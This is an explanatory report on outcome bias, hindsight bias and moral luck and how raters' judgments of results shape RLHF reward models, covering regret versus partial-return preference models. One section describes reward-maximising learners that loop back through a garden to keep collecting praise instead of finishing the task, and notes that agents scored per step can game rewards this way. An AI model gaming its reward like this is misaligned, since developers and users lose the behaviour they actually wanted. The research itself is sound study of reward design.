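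Both endings in that experiment involved a death. In a second experiment, with 241 people, Nobes and colleagues had the burglar escape unharmed, while the boyfriend still died. They also added a version in which Garmess is unarmed and only calls out, startling the visitor, who falls down the stairs. In that version, the result made no reliable difference to any of the ratings, even when the boyfriend died from the fall.

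When Garmess was armed, a death made people rate him as more negligent, more blameworthy and more wrong. Across the whole experiment, the result again affected blame and wrongness mainly by changing how negligent people thought he was, and partly by changing how far they thought he had caused the outcome. The result affected punishment more directly. For each extra point of perceived severity, people added 0.44 points of punishment, including 0.24 directly because of the result and 0.12 because they thought he was more negligent. Most people gave a heavy punishment only if Garmess had been careless and someone had died.

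*They should have known better*, an earlier study by Nobes and Martin, found the same pattern with a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. Only 3.1 per cent of participants wanted to jail the driver when the leaves hid some sticks, compared with 79.8 per cent when they hid two children. This suggests that the wording of a rating task matters. The result may influence raters' judgements of how careless an agent was mainly because it seems foreseeable, but raters who set a penalty may also penalise the harm itself.

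Mediation analysis can't establish whether people judged negligence or blame first. They may blame Garmess because of the death and then call him negligent to justify the blame. Nobes and colleagues think this order is less likely, because changing the weapon changed the negligence ratings independently of the result, but they accept that each judgment may influence the other.

They also didn't ask participants how likely the bad result had been. Kneer and Skoczeń asked this in ten experiments with 2,043 people, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She believes it won't flood this year, so she spends the flood-protection budget on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden storm floods the houses and kills a worker and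 his two children.

People who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had weaker reasons for expecting no flood. The statistical analysis suggested that they blamed her more almost entirely because they thought her reasons were weaker and so saw her as more negligent. This explained less of the effect on punishment, about two-thirds of which came directly from the result.

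In a further experiment, an expert witness testified that the chance of a flood had been 5 per cent. This allowed Kneer and Skoczeń to see how much of the effect remained when everyone had the same figure. These are the effects of the bad result, measured by d, with and without the testimony:

| Judgment | No probability given | Expert gives 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a flood | 0.66 | 0.10 (not significant) |
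| Farmer's reasons to expect no flood | 0.78 | 0.25 (not significant) |
| Negligence | 0.61 | 0.28 (not significant) |
| Blame | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 |

The testimony removed most of the difference in judged probability and roughly halved the effects on blame and punishment. Much of what remained is outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's sense, since people had been told the odds and their judgments still followed the result. It isn't a pure measure of outcome bias, because more than half the participants put the chance above the expert's 5 per cent. In a second story, about a driver speeding through a junction, expert testimony reduced the effects on blame and punishment by only about a quarter.

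### Moral luck

Philosophers call this puzzle moral luck, a term from two 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Suppose two people drive to work with equal care, and a child runs in front of one car and dies. It seems that people should be blamed only for what they can control, yet the unlucky driver tends to attract more blame. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) questioned the common assumption that people would still judge the two drivers differently on reflection. Most of their participants judged lucky and unlucky people alike when they saw both cases side by side. When Kneer and Skoczeń presented two farmers in this way, about 80 per cent of participants gave them the same negligence rating and nearly the same probabilities. More than 60 per cent blamed them equally, but only 49 per cent gave them equal punishment.

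Researchers disagree about whether the effect on judged probability and negligence is an error. Kneer and Skoczeń think it is, because it mostly disappears when people can see that the cases differ only in their results. Nobes and colleagues think it may be reasonable updating. Readers who learn that the intruder was a burglar may never think of an innocent visitor, while those who learn he was the boyfriend discover a possibility that Garmess should perhaps have checked. Fischhoff also accepted that results can teach people something. Someone who knows that the Gurkhas won two of four similar wars might put their chance of victory at 50 per cent, and properly raise it after they win the fifth war. Simple counting would give 60 per cent. That may be a better forecast for a sixth war, but a commander in the fifth had only the first four to go on. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*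 (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias as people's failure to realise how much observing an event has changed their view. A rater can therefore learn something true from a failure and still be wrong to fault the decision maker for not having known it.

### When 10 per cent becomes 30

Hindsight bias alone can reverse a rating, as an example with invented numbers shows. An assistant is deciding whether to spend eight hours setting up a standby copy of a shop's database. Without the copy, 40 hours of work would be lost if the server failed that year. Given the evidence available at the time, the chance of a failure is 10 per cent. The expected loss is four hours (0.10 × 40), so the assistant is right not to spend eight hours preventing it.

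Then the server fails. A rater looks back at the same evidence and concludes that the assistant should have seen a 30 per cent chance of failure. That estimate puts the expected loss at 12 hours (0.30 × 40), so skipping the copy looks like a mistake. The rater hasn't taken off any marks for the bad result itself, and an explanation that compares 12 hours with eight would look reasonable to anyone checking it.

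A shift of this size is larger than average, but in Fischhoff's experiments the estimated probability of one possible ending of the Atlanta near-riot rose from 11.2 to 30.6 per cent. In the database example, the rating changes once the estimate passes 20 per cent, because the expected loss then exceeds the eight hours of work. Fischhoff's average shift of 10.8 points would be just enough to change it. If the copy took 14 hours to set up, the threshold would be 35 per cent, and the rater would still approve of skipping it.

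The server keeps running nine times out of ten, and the rater then has no reason to raise the estimate. Raters make the mistake only after failures, so a developer who mainly sends failed jobs for review will collect far more mistaken ratings than one who samples all jobs.

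## When the result is fair evidence about the decision

Baron and Hershey told their raters everything relevant that the decision maker had known, so the result gave the raters no further evidence about the decision. Shop owners seldom know that much. An owner who checks a database after an assistant has worked on it can see its current state and read the assistant's account of how it got that way, and the database may be the more reliable evidence.

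### What a rater can learn from a failure

In the same paper that demonstrated outcome bias, Baron and Hershey conceded that a result can properly change what a judge believes about actor information, the facts that only the decision maker had. A judge who knows only that a space shuttle has been lost can reasonably presume that somebody made a bad decision.

One example comes from a 1981 study in which nurses read about a colleague who had left a bed railing down. Those who read that the patient then fell out of bed thought a fall had been more likely than those who read that nothing happened. A fall is a clue that the patient was confused or sleeping badly, which the colleague could have noticed at the bedside but the raters could not. The higher estimates may therefore be partly a reasonable inference, even though the pattern looks like hindsight bias.

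The size of a loss can also be evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey accept that it usually makes sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because it is hard to find out what somebody knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. In the database example, the owner can infer that the assistant made no backup if the whole table is gone for good, and that there was one if only the afternoon's orders are missing.

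Baron and Hershey thought results were most useful for judging a decision when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. For example, a careless assistant can write "backed up and tested" in a report as easily as a careful one can, but if it has wrecked a table, it will have a harder time getting that table to open.

Four years later, in *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) turned this concession into a criticism of research in their own field and asked when judging by results is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they objected that studies of the practice had failed to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz replied that researchers can study the practice without settling that question, and that the objection relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy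 of arguing that because A leads to B, and B has happened, A must have happened too. Bad decisions lead to failures, but good decisions sometimes fail as well, so a failure doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Whether it makes a bad decision probable depends on how common bad decisions are and how often good and bad decisions fail.

### One failure and one success

Suppose half of an assistant's decisions are sound. Sound decisions fail 10 per cent of the time and unsound ones fail 40 per cent of the time. In 100 decisions, the 50 sound ones produce 5 failures and the 50 unsound ones produce 20. A rater who knows only that a job failed should therefore put the chance that the decision was sound at 5 in 25, or 20 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

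P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.2

The other 75 jobs succeed, and 45 of those followed sound decisions, so one success raises the chance that the decision was sound from 50 per cent to only 60. Failures are four times as common after unsound decisions as after sound ones, while successes are only one and a half times as common after sound decisions as after unsound ones. With these numbers, a rater is right to give more weight to a failure than to a success.

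The rater usually knows something else, perhaps from reading part of the assistant's log. If the failure rates stay the same, the result matters less as the rater becomes surer that the decision was sound:

| Chance that the decision was sound, before the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% | 93% |
| 99% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

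The second row bears on Lipshitz's objection. The failure is evidence against the decision, since it lowers the chance that the decision was sound by 21 points. But the decision is still more likely than not to have been sound, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it was probably bad.

In the last row, the rater has seen everything the decision maker saw or could have found out, and has judged the decision sound. Soundness depends only on that information, so the result can't change the verdict. The same is true if the rater already knows the decision was unsound. A rater who has the whole log but can't follow it is still in one of the upper rows, as raters of AI systems often are.

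Luck makes a result weaker evidence about the decision. Suppose that, in addition to the earlier failures, a disk fault ruins 30 per cent of jobs regardless of how the assistant worked. Sound decisions now fail 37 per cent of the time and unsound ones 58 per cent. If the rater can't tell which failures the disk caused, one failure lowers the chance that the decision was sound from 50 per cent to 39 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without the disk fault. If the rater knows that the disk caused this failure and would have done so however the assistant had worked, the chance should stay at 50 per cent.

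Results are stronger evidence when the same kind of decision is repeated. Suppose an assistant makes ten such decisions, either all soundly or all unsoundly, with the original failure rates. If one of the ten jobs fails, the chance that the assistant decides soundly rises from 50 per cent to 91. If four fail, it drops to 4 per cent. Training benefits from the same averaging when a model makes many attempts. But the calculation assumes that chance affects each job separately. If one faulty disk ruined all four jobs, the owner should count that as a single piece of bad luck.

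### Pay that depends on results

Employers face a similar problem when they can't see how hard someone works, only what the worker produces, which also depends on luck. Under the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström worked out in 1979, pay should depend on a result, or on any other signal, if it adds to what the employer already knows about the worker's effort.

In a simple version, the worker chooses between high and low effort, and the best contract pays more for results that are relatively more likely under high effort. If the employer can observe effort directly, the contract should reward the effort and ignore the result. Tying pay to the result would only make the worker's income depend on luck, and a worker who dislikes risk would want a higher average wage in return.

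The principle also covers signals that reveal nothing about effort by themselves. For example, the time of a disk failure doesn't show how hard an assistant worked, but together with the missing orders, it helps show that the loss wasn't a sign of laziness. The contract should therefore take the time of the failure into account.

Such a contract differs from a rating in that a lower reward after a failure need not express a lower opinion of the decision. In Holmström's model, the employer designs the contract so that the worker will choose to work hard, and can predict that the worker will. The employer therefore doesn't conclude from a bad result that the worker was lazy, but pays less anyway, because a contract that paid the same after bad results would remove the reason to work hard. A developer who wants to measure decision quality may need different numbers for the same job than a developer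 who wants to create an incentive for care.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom later analysed contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a share of what the worker produces. In the standard version, the best share is 1/(1 + rcσ²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome and σ² is the variance due to luck. If rcσ² equals 1, the worker should get half of the output. If the variance due to luck then triples, the share falls to a quarter. The share falls because workers need compensation for an unpredictable income. That reason doesn't apply directly to a model in training, but noisy rewards do mean that the model needs more attempts to learn the same lesson.

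### Punishment as a lesson

The psychologist Fiery Cushman has proposed another reason to respond to results, which is to teach people to take care. He told the Harvard Gazette (2009) that punishing accidents may be useful because it teaches others when to "watch out". His project report to the US National Science Foundation, published on Grantome, gives the example of a child who accidentally breaks a plate while setting the table. A mild scolding may lead the child to handle plates more carefully next time.

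If people punish accidents to teach whoever caused them, they should care less about accidents when choosing whom to deal with in future, because that choice depends on what the other person is like. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, tested this prediction with 117 students. One student, the roller, chose one of two dice and rolled it to divide $4 with another, the responder. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair die reversed these odds, so a roller could choose it and still end up with all the money.

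Some responders could add up to $2 to the roller's money or take up to $2 away, at no cost to themselves. Others could keep the same roller for another round or switch to a new one. Each responder stated a reaction to every combination of die and result. These are the numbers who reacted to each:

| Responder's options | Reacted to the choice of die | Reacted to the result | Reacted to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
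| Add or take away money (31 people) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Keep or switch rollers (31 people) | 24 | 8 | 3 |

Among responders who reacted to something, 74 per cent of those handling money and 29 per cent of those choosing partners reacted to the result. Among all responders, the figures are 45 and 26 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The gap became statistically significant when Martin and Cushman added the rollers' answers about what they would have done as responders. One reason it was hard to detect is that nine people gave the roller the full $2 whatever happened, apparently because it cost them nothing.

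Another experiment, reported in *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, supports the pattern. Players deciding on a fine gave more weight to what someone had contributed than to what that person had meant to contribute. When deciding whether to exclude someone, they gave more weight to the intended contribution. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise conclude that the weight people give to results and intentions varies with the type of moral judgment.

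Martin and Cushman argue that a general bias would affect every kind of judgment, so it can't easily explain why results matter more for punishment than for choosing a partner. But results did affect partner choice in Baron and Hershey's experiment, where students were more willing to let a classmate choose gambles for them if the classmate had been lucky. The findings may differ because Martin and Cushman's dice game made the roller's intentions obvious, whereas Baron and Hershey's students had to judge how skilfully the classmate chose.

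Punishment in the dice game also served no teaching purpose, as Martin and Cushman acknowledge. The players were anonymous, those who punished would not play with the same roller again, and a roller who had picked the fair die had already made the most generous choice available. Martin and Cushman think that people punish out of a habit that is useful in general but not in this game. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since people would then punish accidents whether or not anyone could learn from them.

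The theory predicts that people will punish less when someone couldn't have acted differently. Cushman's project found this for hypothetical cases such as a person who drops a plate during a seizure, and Martin's dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), also found less punishment for accidents when the person had no control. But people might excuse a seizure simply because they think blaming the person would be unfair. A more direct test would compare how well people learn when others punish them for results with how well they learn when punished for intentions. Cushman's project planned to test this with dice and darts, but its final report doesn't include an answer. Martin and Cushman say that their study doesn't settle the matter.

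### Training a dog that counts its treats

A scolding can teach a child to be careful only if the child works out what it was for. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues studied whether people rely on learners to interpret feedback this way. They compared a learner that treats a reward as a sign that the teacher approves of the action with one that chooses whatever will bring the largest total reward.

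Teachers trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by walking up the left side and along the top, avoiding a garden that covered the other four tiles. After each step, the teacher chose a response on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with a scolding, nothing and praise in between.

Suppose the teacher rewards each correct step along the path and punishes each step into the garden. A dog that reads these responses as approval and disapproval learns the route. A dog that wants the largest total reward may do better by walking most of the way to the house, cutting back through the garden and starting again. It accepts a few scoldings to earn the praise for the path repeatedly, and it never goes inside.

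In the first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that would have rewarded at least one such loop. One six-step loop through the garden earned an average total of 1.20, more than the maximum reward for any single step. Most of these people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore future rewards.

To test whether people stop rewarding the easy steps once a dog has learned them, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had 37 people train one dog that improved over several days, walked the route perfectly for two days and then went round the loop. Twenty-four still gave the loop a positive total reward. In a later version with seven perfect days, the average total was no longer clearly above zero, but people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

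The last three experiments, with 180 people in each, used real learning algorithms. The learners appeared as dogs in two experiments and as a four-year-old boy in the third. Two of the six algorithms were designed to infer what behaviour the teacher wanted, and the other four maximised reward. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the first two to finish the route. The reward maximisers often went back and forth collecting praise.

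The teachers did not reduce their rewards for the easy steps any more when a learner exploited them than when it didn't. The algorithms that were better at maximising reward were generally harder for people to train. But Ho and colleagues showed that all six algorithms could be trained by simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, punished steps into the garden or backwards, and gave nothing for ordinary progress.

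People also seem to interpret the punishment they receive. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

### A learner that takes each score literally

The dog experiments cast doubt on how well the teaching argument applies to AI models. They don't measure outcome bias, because luck didn't affect the result of any step. But a child scolded for breaking a plate knows that the parents still want the table set, while a learner that takes scores literally has no information beyond the scores about what people want.

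Suppose careful handling breaks one plate in 100, careless handling breaks one in 20, and each broken plate takes five points off the learner's score. Careful handling then loses an average of 0.05 points per plate and careless handling loses 0.25. A literal learner will come to leave the plates in the cupboard, because that loses nothing. If each plate that reaches the table unbroken also adds a point, careful handling averages 0.94 points, careless handling 0.70 and the cupboard zero, which gives the learner a reason to be careful. Results can therefore teach a literal learner if the score includes everything the teacher wants, in the right proportions, and the learner makes enough attempts for the luck to average out.

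A single scolding can make a child more careful straight away, but the simple algorithm described earlier responds to a low score by making every action in the attempt less likely, with no step for working out what the rater meant. In RLHF, any such interpretation has to happen earlier, when developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices.

The loops are a danger only when a learner adds up rewards over several steps. A model that gets one score for a whole answer can't earn more by repeating the praised parts, unless the scoring favours repetition. An agent that gets points for each approved step might earn more this way. According to Ho and colleagues, even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. A learner that maximises only its next reward avoids loops over several steps, but it also can't usefully apply what it has learned to later actions.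 Other researchers have built learners that treat human feedback as a signal to interpret, and found that people could teach them more easily. Ho and colleagues didn't test whether people teach differently when they know the learner is an AI system, so their findings may not apply fully to professional raters with detailed instructions.

### How much weight the result deserves

For judging a decision, the weight on the result should rise with what the rater cannot see and fall with the share of luck. A standard formula from statistics makes this exact in a simple case. Suppose the rater has estimated the decision's quality from everything visible, and the result equals the true quality plus luck, measured on the same scale. Let H be the variance of the hidden part of the decision's quality, meaning the part that the rater's estimate misses, and let L be the variance due to luck. If both follow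 bell curves and are independent, the best new estimate moves from the old one towards the result by this fraction of the gap:

weight on the result = H / (H + L)

If H is 4 and L is 12, the rater should move a quarter of the way toward the result. If the rater then reads the log and H falls to 1, the weight on the same result drops to one thirteenth. With ten independent results from decisions of the same quality, the rater can use their average, which reduces L to 1.2. If H is 4, the weight on that average is about 77 per cent.

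When the rater can see everything that matters, as in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game, H is zero and so is the weight. At the other extreme, an owner who sees only the finished database has good reason to rely on it. The owner may still give it too much weight, as Baron and Hershey suspected people do when results are relevant.

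## What a comparison of two behaviours teaches a reward model

When a shop owner prefers the careless database job to the careful one, the developer learns very little about why. The owner may hate losing orders, may think backups waste time, or may believe that the careful assistant caused the loss. To train a reward model on thousands of such choices, the developer has to assume a formula for how raters choose. If the developer assumes that raters judge decisions when they were judging results, or the other way round, the reward model will be wrong about what they value.

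### From choices to scores

Suppose that each segment, meaning the stretch of behaviour shown to the rater, has a score f. Most developers assume that the chance of a rater preferring segment A to segment B follows a logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(f(A) − f(B))))

If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either segment. If A is one point ahead, the rater picks A 73 per cent of the time, and if A is five points ahead, 99.3 per cent of the time. Raters usually pick the better segment, but they make more mistakes when the scores are close. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

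The developer knows the raters' choices but not the scores, so fitting a reward model means adjusting the scores until the formula makes those choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's score should end up about one point higher than B's. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the fit.

The formula doesn't specify what f measures. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two candidates, partial return and regret.

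### What the rater might be scoring

Most research on RLHF assumes that raters compare segments by their partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within each one. Knox and colleagues give an example in which this assumption seems wrong. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. Another escapes a likely crash by scraping along the wall, and loses some reward for the scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

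Regret is the expected reward lost by not making the best available choices. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from situation s if it always makes the best choice. Q\*(s, a) is the total it can expect if it first takes action a and makes the best choices after that. The regret of one choice is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), which is zero for the best choice and positive for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum over its choices. Raters who judge by regret prefer less of it, so their f is regret with a minus sign.

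Q\* is an average over everything that might happen after the action, so regret doesn't depend on what actually happened. Regret is therefore a mathematical measure of decision quality, at least when the agent knows the odds.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, add the change in expected return, which does include luck:

change in expected return = rewards collected + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

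A segment scores well on this measure if the agent's prospects at the end, plus the reward it collected along the way, are better than its prospects at the start.

If nothing is random, this is the same as regret with the sign reversed. An action in a given situation always leads to the same reward r and next situation s′, so Q\*(s, a) = r + V\*(s′), and the regret of the step is V\*(s) − r − V\*(s′). When we add up the steps, the value of every situation in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the total is V\*(start) minus the rewards collected minus V\*(end).

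If chance plays a part, the reward and next situation can be better or worse than the action's average. The gap for each step is r + V\*(s′) − Q\*(s, a), which is the luck of that step. Adding it up over the segment gives a simple relation:

change in expected return = luck − regret

In the database jobs, skipping the backup and test leads to 20 hours of work on average, while doing them takes two, so the careless choice has a regret of 18 hours. Suppose the careful shop spends ten hours re-entering orders if its disk fails, and that this happens too rarely to affect the averages.

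| Job | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup, change works | 0 | +2 | 18 |
| No backup, table wrecked | −400 | −398 | 18 |
| Backup and test, all well | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup and test, disk fails | −12 | −10 | 0 |

Raters who judge by regret prefer either careful job to either careless one. Raters who judge by partial return or by the change in expected return rank the lucky careless job first. The last two measures give the same order here because all four jobs start from the same situation and are over when the segment ends. They can disagree when the segment ends before the consequences occur, as it does for the car heading towards the wall.

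A rater with outcome bias gives luck some weight, but not necessarily full weight, so their judgments fall somewhere between regret and the change in expected return.

### A coin flip that results cannot settle

Knox and colleagues use a small example to show what a developer loses when raters compare results. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or flip a fair coin. In one version the flip yields +11 or −10, an average of +0.5, so the agent should flip. In the other it yields +9 or −10, an average of −0.5, so the agent should take the safe option.

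| Coin flip pays | Best choice | Raters' order by result | Raters' order by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| +11 or −10 | Flip | Win, safe option, loss | Win and loss tied, then safe option |
| +9 or −10 | Safe option | Win, safe option, loss | Safe option, then win and loss tied |

If raters rank the behaviours by result, the order is the same in both versions, so collecting more comparisons would not help a developer learn whether the agent should flip. Ranking by the change in expected return gives the same order, since it only subtracts the same starting value from all three results. If raters rank by regret, the order reverses between the two versions, because a flip is equally good or bad whether it wins or loses.

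Ranking results shows which ones people like more but not how much more, and a choice between gambles depends on how much more. This is an old point from utility theory.

Knox and colleagues call a formula identifiable if unlimited comparisons by raters who follow it contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term partial identifiability for the opposite case, in which several reward functions fit the same feedback equally well. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret formula is identifiable whether or not raters make errors. They also gave two proofs, one of them the coin flip, that partial return isn't identifiable in general if raters never make errors.

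The assumption that raters make no errors matters, because errors can help a developer tell the two versions apart. If raters slip as often as the logistic formula implies, they will choose the safe option, worth 0, over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,100, so telling the versions apart would take a lot of data. If raters were much less sure, so that the wins counted as only 1.1 and 0.9 points in the formula, they would choose the safe option 25 and 29 per cent of the time, and a few thousand comparisons might be enough. Inconsistent raters therefore reveal more about the size of a reward than consistent ones. This works only if their mistakes follow the assumed curve, and Knox and colleagues call relying on such precisely structured errors an undesirable crutch.

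Their other proof doesn't involve chance. To illustrate it with made-up numbers, suppose an agent can leave a room directly for a penalty of 10, or take a two-step detour with a penalty of 4 per step. The detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If the penalty is 6 per step instead, the detour totals 12 and the direct exit is better. Raters who compare single steps by their penalties will prefer a detour step to the direct exit in both cases, so you can't tell from their choices which route is better.

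Partial return also has two problems that remain even if raters make errors. The first arises in tasks whose length depends on what the agent does. Suppose an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step turns the loss into a gain, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever. But comparisons between segments of equal length stay the same, because both segments gain the same amount. The second problem is that comparisons of single steps give no information about how much the future should count relative to the present.

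*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also credits the regret formula with better identifiability. This is a good reason to want raters to judge by regret, but not evidence that they do.

### A gamble that usually pays

In an example invented for this report, a risky option gives a reward of +1 nine times in ten and −20 the other time, so it averages −1.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). A safe option always gives 0. In each comparison, a rater sees one result of the risky option beside the safe 0 and picks the better result, so the rater prefers the risky option 90 per cent of the time.

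If the reward model scores the choice itself, without seeing how it turned out, it has to score the risky option 2.2 points higher (the natural logarithm of 9) to match a 90 per cent preference. A policy trained on those scores learns to take the risky option every time. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 2.2 more precise but brings it no closer to the truth. If raters make errors in the way the logistic formula assumes, they still prefer the risky option 66 per cent of the time.

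A learner that receives the numerical rewards learns to play safe instead, because its average for the risky option settles near −1.1 once it has tried the option often enough to see some losses. Both learners use results, but the comparisons mislead because they discard the size of the loss. A rater would have the same 90 per cent preference if the loss were 200 or 2,000.

Including the result in the reward model's input helps only a little. Raters who make no mistakes then teach it that a win beats the safe option, which beats a loss. Scores of +1, 0 and −1 fit that order as well as +1, 0 and −20 do, but the first set gives the risky option an average of +0.8. The policy will avoid the risk only if the reward model happens to score the loss as more than nine times as large as the win. In principle, the reward model could again learn the true size of the loss from raters' mistakes, but under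 the logistic formula raters would prefer a loss of 20 to the safe 0 only once in about 485 million comparisons.

Raters who go by regret would get this right from very few examples. The risky option has a regret of 1.1 however it turns out, so they prefer the safe one even when shown a win. But they have to know or work out that the risky option loses one time in ten, and they can't learn that from a single result.

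### What people preferred in a delivery game

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to drive a van around a ten-by-ten grid in a game. Reaching the destination earned $50 in play money and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. An ordinary square of road cost $1 and a brick one $2. Some squares had a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1.

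The workers then saw pairs of short drives, mostly three moves long, and said which they preferred. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 people for scoring poorly on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a drive that hit a sheep over one that didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

The researchers measured each formula's fit by its average loss, which is lower when the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

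| Formula | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret fits better, though neither formula predicts individual choices at all closely. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two formulas disagree, so its advantage might be smaller for typical pairs. A separate check also supports regret. Among pairs with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to prefer the drive that left the van better placed.

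Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the choices, worked out the best driving policy for each and measured how much reward that policy actually earned. With about 180 preferences or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, although the policies from regret nearly always earned slightly more. With about 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often. These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers had added solely to improve partial return's performance. With only the first batch, partial return produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

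This was a test from 2022 on a tiny problem, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found the same pattern in the baseline groups of experiments that displayed each drive's partial return or regret, trained the raters or reworded the question. These are the percentages of choices that each formula predicted correctly:

| Baseline group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery grid, 42 people, pairs selected by the 2022 method | 48.6 | 55.9 |
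| Delivery grid, 10 people, randomly generated drives | 53.7 | 68.8 |
| Delivery grid, 9 people, randomly generated drives | 54.8 | 69.9 |
| Grid with a spaceship instead of a van, 10 people | 60.0 | 72.9 |

Every move in these grids had one fixed effect, so regret and the change in expected return were identical, and the data can't separate them. The experiments show that people consider where the van ended up as well as the reward collected in a clip. They don't show whether people ignore luck, because no outcome depended on it.

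Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran a small test involving chance. They added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so that entering one was a good bet far from the destination and a bad bet close to it. In the baseline group of ten people, the change in expected return predicted 67.8 per cent of choices and regret predicted 65.9 per cent. With so few people, a gap of 1.9 points doesn't settle which measure predicts choices better. The studies of surgery and gambles are larger and bear more directly on luck, and the result clearly affected people's ratings in them.

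Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge by results or by regret, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that a developer can learn from a comparison of results that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from a comparison by regret that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer might want both kinds of judgment, since together they contain more information than either alone, provided the developer knows which kind each rater gave.

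### When the rater is wrong about the world

The regret formula assumes that raters can recognise good choices, but they may not be able to when the agent knows more than they do. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. A rater wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. The rater believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and therefore prefers the robot to go left. In fact the left side is a dead end. A learner that knows the real layout and assumes the rater does too will wrongly conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

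The same could happen in the shop. An owner who wrongly believes that the hosting company copies the database every hour will prefer the assistant that skips the backup. A developer who assumes that the owner compared the assistants by regret, calculated with the true risks, will conclude that the owner doesn't much mind losing data.

Marklund and Van Roy instead propose the bootstrapped return, which adds the rater's estimate of future reward to the reward collected in the segment. The developer fits two functions, one for what the rater wants and one for what the rater expects to happen next. The false belief about the left side then affects the fitted expectations but not the fitted goals. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers the right goals under certain assumptions, including that raters' choices between segments of any length are consistent with how they imagine the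 future.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2025) uses the same formula and gives an example from chess. Raters often prefer games in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because the capture helps the player win. If the reward model can't separate what raters want from the means they expect to achieve it, the policy may learn to capture queens even when that doesn't help it win.

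The bootstrapped return deals with false beliefs but not with luck. It uses the situation where the segment actually ended, so a lucky step counts in the agent's favour, as it does in the change in expected return. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret. Its formula requires raters to understand only how events unfold under the policy they are evaluating, which may be much less than they would need to recognise the best possible choice.

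### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why models trained on the assumption that people judge by partial return work so well, even if people don't judge that way. The partial return and regret formulas both add up a number for each step and put the difference between the totals into the logistic curve. The number is the step's reward in the partial return formula and the advantage, Q\* − V\*, in the regret formula. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. If raters go by regret and the developer fits the partial return formula, the developer gets an estimate of the advantage and mistakes it for a reward.

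With a perfect estimate, the mistake doesn't harm the final policy. In every situation, the best action scores zero and any other action scores less, so an agent gets the highest total by always choosing the best action. Training can become easier, because the agent can tell from each score whether the action was right without waiting for its consequences. In the 2023 paper's simulations, agents learned faster from these scores than from the true reward.

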